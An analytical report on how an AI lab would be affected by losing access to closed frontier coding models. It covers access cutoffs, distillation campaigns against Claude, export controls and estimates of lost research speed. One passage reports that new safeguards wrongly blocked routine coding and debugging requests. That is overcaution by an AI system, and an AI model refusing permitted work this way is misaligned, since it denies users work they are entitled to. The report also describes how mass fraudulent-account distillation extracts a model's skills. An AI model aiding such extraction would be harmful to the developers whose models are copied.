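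### OpenAI and Windsurf in 2025

Anthropic announced on August 1, 2025 that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before GPT-5 launched, which broke Anthropic's terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models for benchmarking and safety was standard in the industry. The American Bazaar reports that Anthropic said it would keep providing access for those two purposes.

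Only Anthropic has said that OpenAI's engineers used Claude Code for their everyday work, and it was praising its own product at the time. If they did, one of the world's leading labs preferred a competitor's coding agent to its own in mid-2025. But OpenAI's staff could have been running Claude Code just to see how GPT-5 compared.

No source confirms what OpenAI used after it lost access to Claude in August 2025, but it probably used its own tools, since it had Codex and released GPT-5 about a week later. OpenAI says that a year later its researchers were using its GPT-5.6 Sol. Any loss seems to have been temporary, but a lab that cannot train a frontier model would not recover in the same way.

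Windsurf had a different problem because Claude was part of the coding tool it sells. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before ending nearly all of its direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. The main reason was news that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

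When Windsurf lost access to Claude, its first choice was to get Claude through other companies that hosted it. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition bought the company, explains that these hosts could supply some capacity, but not enough for everyone. Windsurf therefore removed direct access for free users, who could still connect their own Anthropic accounts. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter and called the model a strong alternative. The statement does not mention open-weight models, none of which was a good coding agent at the time.

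Some customers left Windsurf rather than wait for it to regain access to Claude. Ronald Mannak, a start-up founder who had used Windsurf since late 2024, switched to Cursor for easier access to Claude 4, according to The American Bazaar. Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 on July 16, about six weeks after the cutoff.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, every customer lost Anthropic's newest models at once. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on July 1. These dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

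Users had only a few hours' warning. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a request every minute, and reports in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the requests began to fail at 9:59 p.m. The error message told users to switch to Opus 4.8. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a government can in principle restrict a lab's use of its own model.

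All the older Claude models stayed available, so the suspension tested only the loss of the newest model, which is the mildest kind of denial. Even that test was weak, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few teams could have come to depend on it. Developers who had been trying it went back to GPT-5.5 or earlier Opus models, according to The Next Web.

The best usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated the percentage of the text users sent through OpenRouter that went to each company's models.

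| Developer | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 23–29 | Change from June 9–15 to June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (GLM) | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | +6.7 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.5 | +1.6 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3 | 14.3 | 15.1 | +0.8 |
| Google | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.3 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9 | 24.5 | 22.1 | −2.4 |
| Tencent | 13.6 | 13.2 | 10.6 | −2.6 |
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.6 | −3.1 |
| MiniMax | 12.0 | 15.6 | 11.3 | −4.3 |

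*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The totals can't show this because they don't track individual users. MiniMax lost more share than Anthropic over the same two weeks (4.3 points compared with 3.1), though nobody had suspended MiniMax's models. GLM's new users could have come from either company, or from DeepSeek or Tencent.

The daily figures suggest that the release of GLM-5.2 mattered more than the suspension. If users had turned to GLM because they had lost Fable, its traffic should have risen from June 13. Instead it fell over the weekend, and on Monday, June 15, it was still only 50 billion tokens, below its usual 63 billion. It jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion on Wednesday, when it published the weights. (The weekly shares appear to leave out the older GLM-5.1, which had one or two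 per cent before then.)

Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter fell only 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of Fable's release to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. Even after losing the newest Claude, users were sending more text to the older Claude models than they had at the start of the month, when weekly traffic was about 4.6 trillion tokens (19.1% of 24 trillion), so most people who wanted Claude apparently accepted a slightly older model.

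OpenRouter's users are not typical of AI labs, which usually buy from Anthropic directly. Many of these users choose models by price. Fortune (2026) reports that the service's four most popular models in the week of the order were all Chinese. Chen and Soni report that by early July, GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models there. That ranking presumably counts each model separately, since Anthropic's models together still had more than twice GLM's share.

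Developers who tried GLM-5.2 during the suspension disagreed about it. On the forum Hacker News, some reported building a chat bot and a coding agent over a weekend for $20 and said nothing felt wrong. Others complained that the model went in circles, doubted itself and invented side tasks. It used about 42,000 tokens per task, as many as Opus 4.8 but 2.6 times as many as GPT-5.5, which offsets some of the savings from its low price. The analyst Poe Zhao expected developers to send part of their work to GLM-5.2 rather than replace their existing model with it.

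The suspension did make companies more cautious. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that more of them adopted Chinese models because they feared that other services might suddenly disappear. That fear had some basis, since the government also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, and for a short time the newest models of two leading companies were under government limits. Spending on a Chinese model as a backup doesn't show that a company considers it as good as Claude.

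Even after Fable 5 returned, it was not the main Claude model for most businesses. The payments company Ramp tracks AI spending by businesses that use its cards. Its July breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models, which Willison reproduces, put Opus 4.8 first with 28.0% and Sonnet 4.6 second with 8.3%. Willison thinks Fable's high price made it less popular. Anthropic's new safeguards may also have contributed, because they wrongly blocked more requests during routine coding and debugging and passed them to the older Opus 4.8.

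A research lab that had moved its long experiments to Fable would have lost more than these businesses did. In METR's pilot, people with Fable 5 finished a research task about 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. If a lab's work had slowed by that factor for all 18 days of the suspension, it would have done ten days' worth of work and lost eight. The loss must have been smaller for nearly everyone, since Opus 4.8 is better than Opus 4.6 and only part of a lab's work resembles METR's task.

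## Whether strong open-weight models would keep appearing

Nobody can withdraw a model that a lab has already downloaded, but the downloaded copy doesn't improve. The length of tasks that closed models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months, which would make it about ten times as long in a year (2^(12/3.6)). A lasting fallback therefore requires new open-weight models. Most would come from Chinese developers, and Anthropic alleges that several of them train their models partly on Claude's outputs.

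The effect of a cutoff on those successors depends on who loses access. Moonshot and Alibaba can carry on as before if a single American lab loses Claude. Anthropic already bans them from using Claude, so any Claude outputs they collect come through intermediaries. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made their models much harder to copy, a lab could lose its closed tools just as progress in open-weight models slowed.

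### How coding skill passes from one model to another

To copy a coding agent's skills by distillation, a developer first collects tasks, such as bugs in public code with tests that detect them. A script gives each task to the stronger model, called the teacher, and records every file the teacher opens, every command it runs, every error message, and every edit. The developer discards the runs that fail the tests and trains its own model, the student, on the rest.

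At each step t of a transcript, the student sees the history h_t, meaning everything up to that point, and assigns a probability p to the action a_t that the teacher took next. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum:

−Σ log p(a_t | h_t)

A step adds 2.3 to the sum if the student gives the teacher's next command a probability of 10%, but only 0.2 if the probability is 80%. Training reduces this sum, so the student gradually learns to do what the teacher would have done. Transcripts are valuable because GitHub has millions of finished fixes but few records of how programmers found them.

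Imitation works less well when the student model makes a mistake that its teacher would not have made, because the teacher's transcripts contain few examples of how to recover. On long tasks, such mistakes add up. Reinforcement learning helps because the student learns from its own attempts. A teacher is useful in reinforcement learning too, since it can write practice tasks and grade answers that no automatic test can check.

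Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that developers collected Claude's responses for direct training or used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. It alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics and write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

### Anthropic's accusations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of a similar campaign using almost 25,000 accounts. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives the dates and volume of that campaign, and The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*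 describes its targets.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Date | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Announced February 2026 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Announced February 2026 | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Announced February 2026 | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |

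A coding task takes many exchanges, one for each step. If each task took 50 exchanges (an invented figure), Alibaba would have collected about 576,000 runs and DeepSeek 3,000.

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses and data attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, these data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

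Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and the company uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips. Some of the traffic may have been ordinary programming, since many Chinese developers used Claude for their own work. Anthropic says it can tell the difference because the suspicious prompts were highly repetitive and concentrated on a few abilities.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none of the four companies seems to have published a detailed reply. Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate when labs apply it to their own models. Fortune (2026) raises the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Osmonbekov (2026) adds that current US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

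### How much of the progress distillation explains

Anthropic says the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but gives no figure. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China also concluded that much of the labs' apparent progress depends on extraction.

Open-weight models' longer lag on private benchmarks fits this view, since a student model that had mostly imitated a teacher could easily show this pattern. But a model that its developers had tuned to well-known tests or trained with less computing power could show it too, so these results are weak evidence about distillation.

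The developers have also done much that copying cannot explain. DeepSeek designed V4 to need a quarter of its predecessor's computation on long texts, and it could not have learned how from Claude's answers. It also trained V4 by having it practise with real tools on DeepSeek's own platform. Moonshot and Alibaba each trained a model with more than two trillion parameters, which takes huge amounts of text and computing power however many transcripts they had.

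The amount of alleged distillation doesn't predict which models are best, either. DeepSeek had by far the fewest alleged exchanges, yet V4 Pro, released two months after the accusation, had the shortest lag in the Artificial Analysis series. Neither accusation names Zhipu, whose GLM-5.3 is level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the corrected SWE-bench Pro. But Anthropic may have missed some campaigns, and developers could have copied other companies' models. Zhipu could even have distilled Claude indirectly, by training on the outputs of an open-weight model that was itself trained on Claude's outputs.

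K3's result on the training speedrun is harder to explain by imitation. When Moonshot unveiled K3 in July, Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total, so Opus 4.8 was probably the strongest Claude model that Moonshot could have collected much data from. K3 still got further than Opus 4.8, although the speedrun's results vary enough that this could be luck.

Distillation probably helped most of these developers improve their coding agents sooner, though nobody has shown by how many months. It is unlikely to be the main source of the models' abilities.

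A controlled experiment could measure how much of a model's improvement in post-training comes from distilling closed models. A developer would post-train two copies of one base model with the same computing budget, one on closed models' transcripts and the other using only the developer's own tasks and reinforcement learning. Suppose the base model solves 20% of a set of private tasks, the copy with transcripts solves 50% and the other solves 41% (all invented figures). Distillation would then account for nine of the 30 points gained, or 30%. The developer would also have to exclude closed models' outputs, which are now all over the internet, from the base model's training data.

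No developer seems to have published such an experiment on a model near the frontier, and a company accused of theft has little reason to. Anthropic could attempt a rougher version, because it observed MiniMax's campaign from data collection to the model's release. It could test whether MiniMax's model improved more in the abilities the campaign targeted than in others.

Anthropic's new safeguards may provide another test of how much distillation matters. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. If distillation matters a great deal and the safeguards work, models trained on data collected since then should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, which is probably too early to show any effect.

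Even if distillation were stopped completely, developers would still have other sources of training data. The House committees also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

### Licences and paid tiers

Developers can also limit what others do with their models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a condition that Moonshot attached to K3's weights in July. A company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. The licence for Kimi K2 required only that companies above certain sizes display the model's name.

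Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* concludes that companies can still use K3 internally for free. That should be true for a university group or an ordinary software company, but may not be for every AI lab. The condition covers use "for any commercial purpose", so a lab that sells its own model service might need Moonshot's permission even to use K3 for internal coding. A lab should check this before it needs the model.

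Despite the condition, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own prices. But Moonshot can set stricter terms for its next model, and the House committees warn that Chinese developers have begun trying to make money from users who adopted their models for free.

A developer can also withhold the weights of its best model. Alibaba has tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud, according to Interconnected. It still released the weights of Qwen3.8 Max in August, so cloud-only access has not replaced open release. If it did, a lab could still rent the model, but Alibaba could cut off access just as Anthropic could.

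### Rules in Beijing

*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reported in July that China's commerce ministry had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The talks covered both closed and more open models, including unreleased ones. Two sources said any limits might apply only to future models. At a separate meeting in May, Chinese legal experts proposed keeping the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restricting them to domestic use.

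The draft rules that followed on October 16 were much milder towards open-weight models. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster gave these thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 operations of training computation, more than two trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). K3 and Qwen3.8 Max exceed the parameter limit. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are well below it, but a strong smaller model could still qualify by ranking in the top ten.

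A model that crossed a threshold might still be released. According to the same account, open-source technology would get an automatic licence, which lets a company export as soon as it files a report. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration within a week. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers recent models and some forthcoming ones.

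The rules for hacking tools could matter more for coding agents. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) says the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding vulnerabilities. Agents that find ordinary bugs well are usually good at finding security flaws too, so a strict reading could cover general coding models.

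The registration system also gives Beijing a way to delay or refuse a future release without passing a new law. Public consultation closed on November 15, and the final wording will determine how automatic the licences are.

### Proposals in Washington

The US government cannot stop Moonshot from publishing weights, but it can make them risky for American labs to use. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in July officials were considering security warnings and limits on government purchases. In 2025, the Commerce Department had examined the stronger step of adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which restricts dealings with listed companies. Zhipu is on the list, yet American users can still download its models. Zhou found that, as of mid-October, the government had not listed any developer over distillation.

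In November, officials were discussing a weaker measure. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports a plan that would require American companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use. A lab could comply and keep using a Chinese model as its fallback, though some labs might choose a weaker American model to avoid the publicity.

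A lab that rents a model is more exposed to new restrictions than one that runs a downloaded copy. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, an export-control expert and former Biden administration official, who argues that courts might treat a download as an exempt transfer of information. A hosting company that signs a revenue agreement with Moonshot is clearly doing business with it, so sanctions could force the host to stop. K3's licence therefore makes American hosts easier to regulate than they were when they could download a model and sell access. A lab with its own copy of the weights would still need a lawful way to get the next version.

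### Why developers would probably keep releasing weights

Moonshot has strong commercial reasons to keep publishing its models' weights. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, according to Interconnected, so the company published the weights of later ones. That made it known abroad and brought it feedback from programmers. Moonshot also has too few chips to serve everyone, and K3's licence lets it earn money when other companies run the model on theirs. Some customers won't send their data to a Chinese company, so Moonshot can reach them only by offering weights they can download.

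The Chinese government has supported this approach. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises Congress on China, describes open development as part of a strategy to spread AI quickly through the economy. The House committees say that state funds and subsidised computing help leading developers sustain heavy losses. This support makes continued release more likely for now, but it also means a policy change could affect many developers at once.

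Developers have also kept releasing strong models despite the accusations and draft rules. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after Beijing proposed its controls. Strong releases would stop in the next year only if policy or business conditions changed sharply.

If Chinese releases did stop, labs would still have non-Chinese models such as Reflection AI's Beam, Thinking Machines' Inkling and Amazon's Ergo. Switching to them would at first add about three months to the lag. American support for open models is also growing. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill to promote them, and the House committees recommend building an American alternative.

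### How quickly the lag could grow

Open-weight models currently lag closed ones by three to five months, but their developers can still collect closed models' outputs, and many of their engineers can use closed agents. A broad cutoff could remove both advantages, so a lab may face a longer lag a year after losing access than on the day it lost it.

Suppose the lag is L months at the time of the cutoff, and open-weight models then improve at a fraction r of closed models' pace. After t months the lag is:

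L + (1 − r)t

The table shows the position a year after the cutoff, with L set at four months. The values of r are invented, and the last column assumes that closed models' task lengths keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Open-weight progress relative to closed | Lag after a year | Closed models' task length relative to open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Same pace | 4 months | 2.2 times |
| 80% | 6.4 months | 3.4 times |
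| 50% | 10 months | 6.9 times |
| No new models | 16 months | 22 times |

The bottom row also describes a lab that never replaces the model it first downloaded.

Losing distillation could also increase the lag once, rather than steadily. If distillation just lets developers catch up a fixed three months sooner, the lag would rise from four months to seven and stay there. A lab could plan around a constant lag more easily than one that keeps growing.

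A cutoff could also help open-weight developers. Companies that lost Claude or Codex would become customers for hosted open-weight models, and some would share their improvements. The added revenue would pay for more chips. If these gains outweighed the loss of closed models' outputs, r could exceed one and the lag would shrink.

How far open-weight models would fall behind depends heavily on how long the cutoff lasts. Even if their progress fell to half the pace of closed models, the lag would grow by six weeks during a three-month cutoff, which is less than the current uncertainty about the size of the lag. Over two years, it would grow by a year.

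## Estimating the research speed lost

No lab, evaluator or government seems to have published an estimate of how much research a lab would lose without closed frontier tools. The closest evidence is a METR (2026) survey of how much 349 technical workers valued AI tools, conducted between February and April 2026. The median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month. METR calls this weak evidence because Claude estimated the salaries, some respondents gave amounts above their full pay, and most of the value of an employee's faster work goes to the employer. METR also asked about losing AI tools altogether, whereas a lab with an open-weight fallback would lose only part of the benefit.

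Any estimate therefore has to start from assumptions, mainly about how much of a lab's work agents do and how much more slowly the fallback would do it.

### A formula for lost speed

Suppose agents can do a share f of a lab's research work, measured by the time it took before AI, and do that share s times as fast as people alone. The rest takes as long as before. The lab's research then goes S times as fast overall:

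S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that haven't sped up limit how fast the whole job can go. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an example at the company, where engineers began to produce so much code that human review became a bottleneck.

If f is 0.5 and closed tools make s equal to 4, work that used to take 100 hours takes 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 hours, so S is 1.60. If an open-weight fallback lowers s to 2.5, the same work takes 50 + 20 = 70 hours, and S is 1.43. The lab's research would then go 11% slower, losing about 1.3 months of work a year.

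If agents can do 80% of the work, the total time is 40 hours at the faster of the same two speeds and 52 hours at the slower. S falls from 2.50 to 1.92, a loss of 23%, or about 2.8 months a year.

The value of 0.5 has some support from Kwa (2026), which uses it for the share of time that AI researchers spent coding before AI because it was roughly the median of what people Kwa asked found reasonable. A share of 0.8 would fit a lab that also lets agents run and interpret most of its experiments. Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate of four for how much AI multiplied their output, but this covered all their work, not just the part that agents do. The 2.5 for open-weight models is a guess, since nobody has measured it.

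A lab doesn't have to know how fast it would be without AI, which is the hardest input to measure. It can use the share of its time that now goes into work done with agents, w, and the factor r by which that work would slow down:

loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + w(r − 1))

In the first example, agent work takes 12.5 of the 62.5 hours, so w is 20%. With the fallback, that work takes 1.6 times as long, so r is 1.6 and the loss is again 11%. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 suggests that r is about 1.8 for a four-month gap, at least on one research task. That would raise the loss to 14%, or to 29% in a lab where agent work takes half the time.

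### When researchers change what they work on

The formula assumes that a lab does the same mix of work whatever tools it has. But researchers produce more code when their tools make it easier. They might test ten variants of an idea instead of carefully choosing two. A lab that works this way depends more on its agents, so it would lose more research speed by switching to slower ones.

Kwa's model allows for this with one more number, the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other research work. In the notation used here, the speed-up is:

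S = [f × s^(σ−1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is zero, code and other work are needed in fixed proportions, and the expression reduces to Amdahl's law. When σ is one, it becomes S = s^f. The table applies the expression to the first example, where f is 0.5 and s falls from 4 to 2.5.

| σ | S with closed tools | S with fallback | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed mix of work) | 1.60 | 1.43 | 11% |
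| 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 16% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 21% |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 2.50 | 1.75 | 30% |

Kwa argues that σ is at least 0.5 at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the mix of work were fixed and coding had taken up half of contributors' time, code output could at most have doubled, however fast the agents were. Even with σ at 0.5, agents would have to make coding 23 times as fast to explain the increase, and Kwa doubts that they do.

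This is a good reason to think 11% is too low, but probably not a reason to adopt 21% or 30%. Much of the extra code may have little value. Kwa mentions METR colleagues building a web interface for long agent runs, which nobody would have written by hand. AI also tends to write more lines for the same function, 1.2 to 2.6 times as many in one small METR sample. If researchers produce extra code because it's easy and fun, output goes up eightfold without research depending on it to the same degree.

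### Trials with software developers

METR's randomised trials are the most careful measurements of how AI affects developers' speed, but they are now old and compare AI with no AI. In the early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), so a cutoff would not have slowed the developers on those tasks, although they believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%.

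METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers, so both include zero. An 18% time saving makes a developer 1.22 times as fast, far below the factors that lab staff report.

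METR thinks the true effect was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Losing a good agent would slow developers most on tasks like these. Other participants worked on something else while an agent ran, which made task times hard to measure.

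A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found speed-ups between 5% and 25%, depending on the task and the developer. Those figures are for open-source maintainers using the tools of late 2025, so even the highest would be a poor guide to the speed-up at an AI lab in December 2026.

### Surveys of staff

Surveys are more recent and give larger numbers. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. The two figures differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

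Value is the better input for estimating lost research, but the survey probably overstates it too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and half the respondents regularly used Claude Code. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could inspect the public work of two, and judged that both had overstated the value.

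In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, explains that a literal fourfold increase would help the company as much as having staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considered that very unlikely.

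The surveys behind Anthropic's earlier system cards, for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, each had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) reviewed the survey evidence in Anthropic's February risk report and objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. None of the surveys asked about open-weight models. Someone who says Claude makes them four times as productive may believe GLM would make them three times as productive, or one and a half times.

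### One lab's overall progress

METR's assessment of Anthropic measures the models the lab produces instead of relying on self-reports. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They mainly used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

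Anthropic stated in a public document in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. Other reasonable ways of handling the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the reasons.

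Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt, an informed outsider, had predicted a research speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for this year, while the system card for Opus 5.5 gives an estimate of at least 1.5x.

These figures give an upper bound on how much a cutoff would slow a lab's research. If AI makes a lab's models improve 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's assessment, then losing all AI would slow progress by 41% (1 − 1/1.7). A lab that keeps an open-weight model would slow down by less. Most labs also have less to lose than Anthropic, whose speed-up comes partly from internal models that other labs can't buy.

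### How far computing power limits the loss

Faster researchers still have to wait for chips. If a lab has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month, better agents can help it prepare them sooner and choose them more carefully, but the lab still can't run 150. A slower fallback therefore slows overall research progress less than it slows the researchers' own work.

If labour and computing power count equally, as Cotra assumes, progress grows with the square root of labour (an exponent of 0.5). The table applies this and other exponents to the two worked examples.

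| Power on labour | Loss when f = 0.5 | Loss when f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (chips are no limit) | 11% | 23% |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's estimate) | 6.0% | 13% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 5.5% | 12% |
| 0.25 (chips are a severe limit) | 2.8% | 6% |

Researchers disagree about which row is closest to the truth. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's assessment as evidence that extra labour roughly doubled Anthropic's speed before computing power limited it. That would rule out the strongest versions of the limit, such as the bottom row or anything below it. Davidson still thinks chips could become the main obstacle later.

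Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in the compute used for experiments also contributed. When AI makes researchers faster, a lab has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Counting that growth cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because training a model and testing ideas for it are different uses of chips.

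If Tadepalli is right, Davidson's evidence against a severe limit is weaker, because Anthropic's labour and chips both increased. The square root is a reasonable middle assumption, close to the 0.55 that both Kwa and Tadepalli take from Greenblatt. Neither number comes from an experiment in which a lab's labour changed while its chips stayed fixed, which is roughly what a sudden cutoff would be.

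Kwa assumes that a lab's chips triple every year. With Greenblatt's exponents, that raises research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so a 6% loss equals about six weeks of growth. A lab with money could make up for a weaker coding agent by getting its next chips a little earlier.

The calculation assumes that the fallback uses the chips as well as the closed agent did, which may not hold. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, Kimi K3 used its server for longer than Fable 5 did to reach the same result. When chips are limited, slow coding delays research less, but wasted experiments delay it more. If a weaker agent wasted an extra tenth of a lab's experiments (an invented figure) on bad ideas or its own bugs, the loss in the first example would rise from 5.5% to about 10% under the square-root assumption.

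### Treating the fallback as last season's closed tools

The open-weight lag gives a separate estimate of the loss, because a lab that switches to a model four months behind goes back roughly to the closed tools of four months ago. On the figures from Kinniment and colleagues, a four-month lag would cut the time horizon of the best public models from 27 hours to about 12.5, and an eight-month lag would cut it to about 6.

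Many of a lab's tasks are far easier than the ones at an agent's horizon, so research with the fallback doesn't necessarily go half or a quarter as fast. METR also measures a task's length by how long it would take a new hire or a freelancer with no background knowledge, and someone who knows the project may finish a two-hour task in far less time. Agents do worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

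With a few more assumptions, horizons can still give a rough estimate of speed. Kimi K2 Thinking succeeded on 50% of 58-minute tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks, so its odds of success were about four times higher on tasks about a quarter as long. If current models follow the same pattern, a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t).

| Task length | Closed model (27 hours) | Four months behind (12.5 hours) | Eight months behind (6 hours) |
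|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 93% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 87% | 76% | 60% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 32% | 18% |

We assume that a typical task takes an engineer four hours without AI, that briefing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and that the engineer has to do the whole task by hand whenever the agent fails. With the closed model, the engineer spends 0.5 + 0.13 × 4, or about one hour per task, which is 3.9 times as fast as working without AI. The same calculation gives 2.7 times for a model four months behind and 1.9 times for one eight months behind. The values of 4 and 2.5 in the first formula are therefore plausible, although nobody has measured them directly.

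If half the lab's work consists of such tasks, the loss is 8% for the four-month lag and 18% for the eight-month lag. Dividing every horizon by ten, to allow for messier work, greatly reduces the total time agents save but raises the loss for the four-month lag only to 9%.

Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. If that multiple grew at a constant percentage rate, going back four months from March 2026 would reduce the value of their work by 13%, and going back eight months would reduce it by 25%. These estimates rely on people's memory of how much AI helped them, which they misjudge even in the present.

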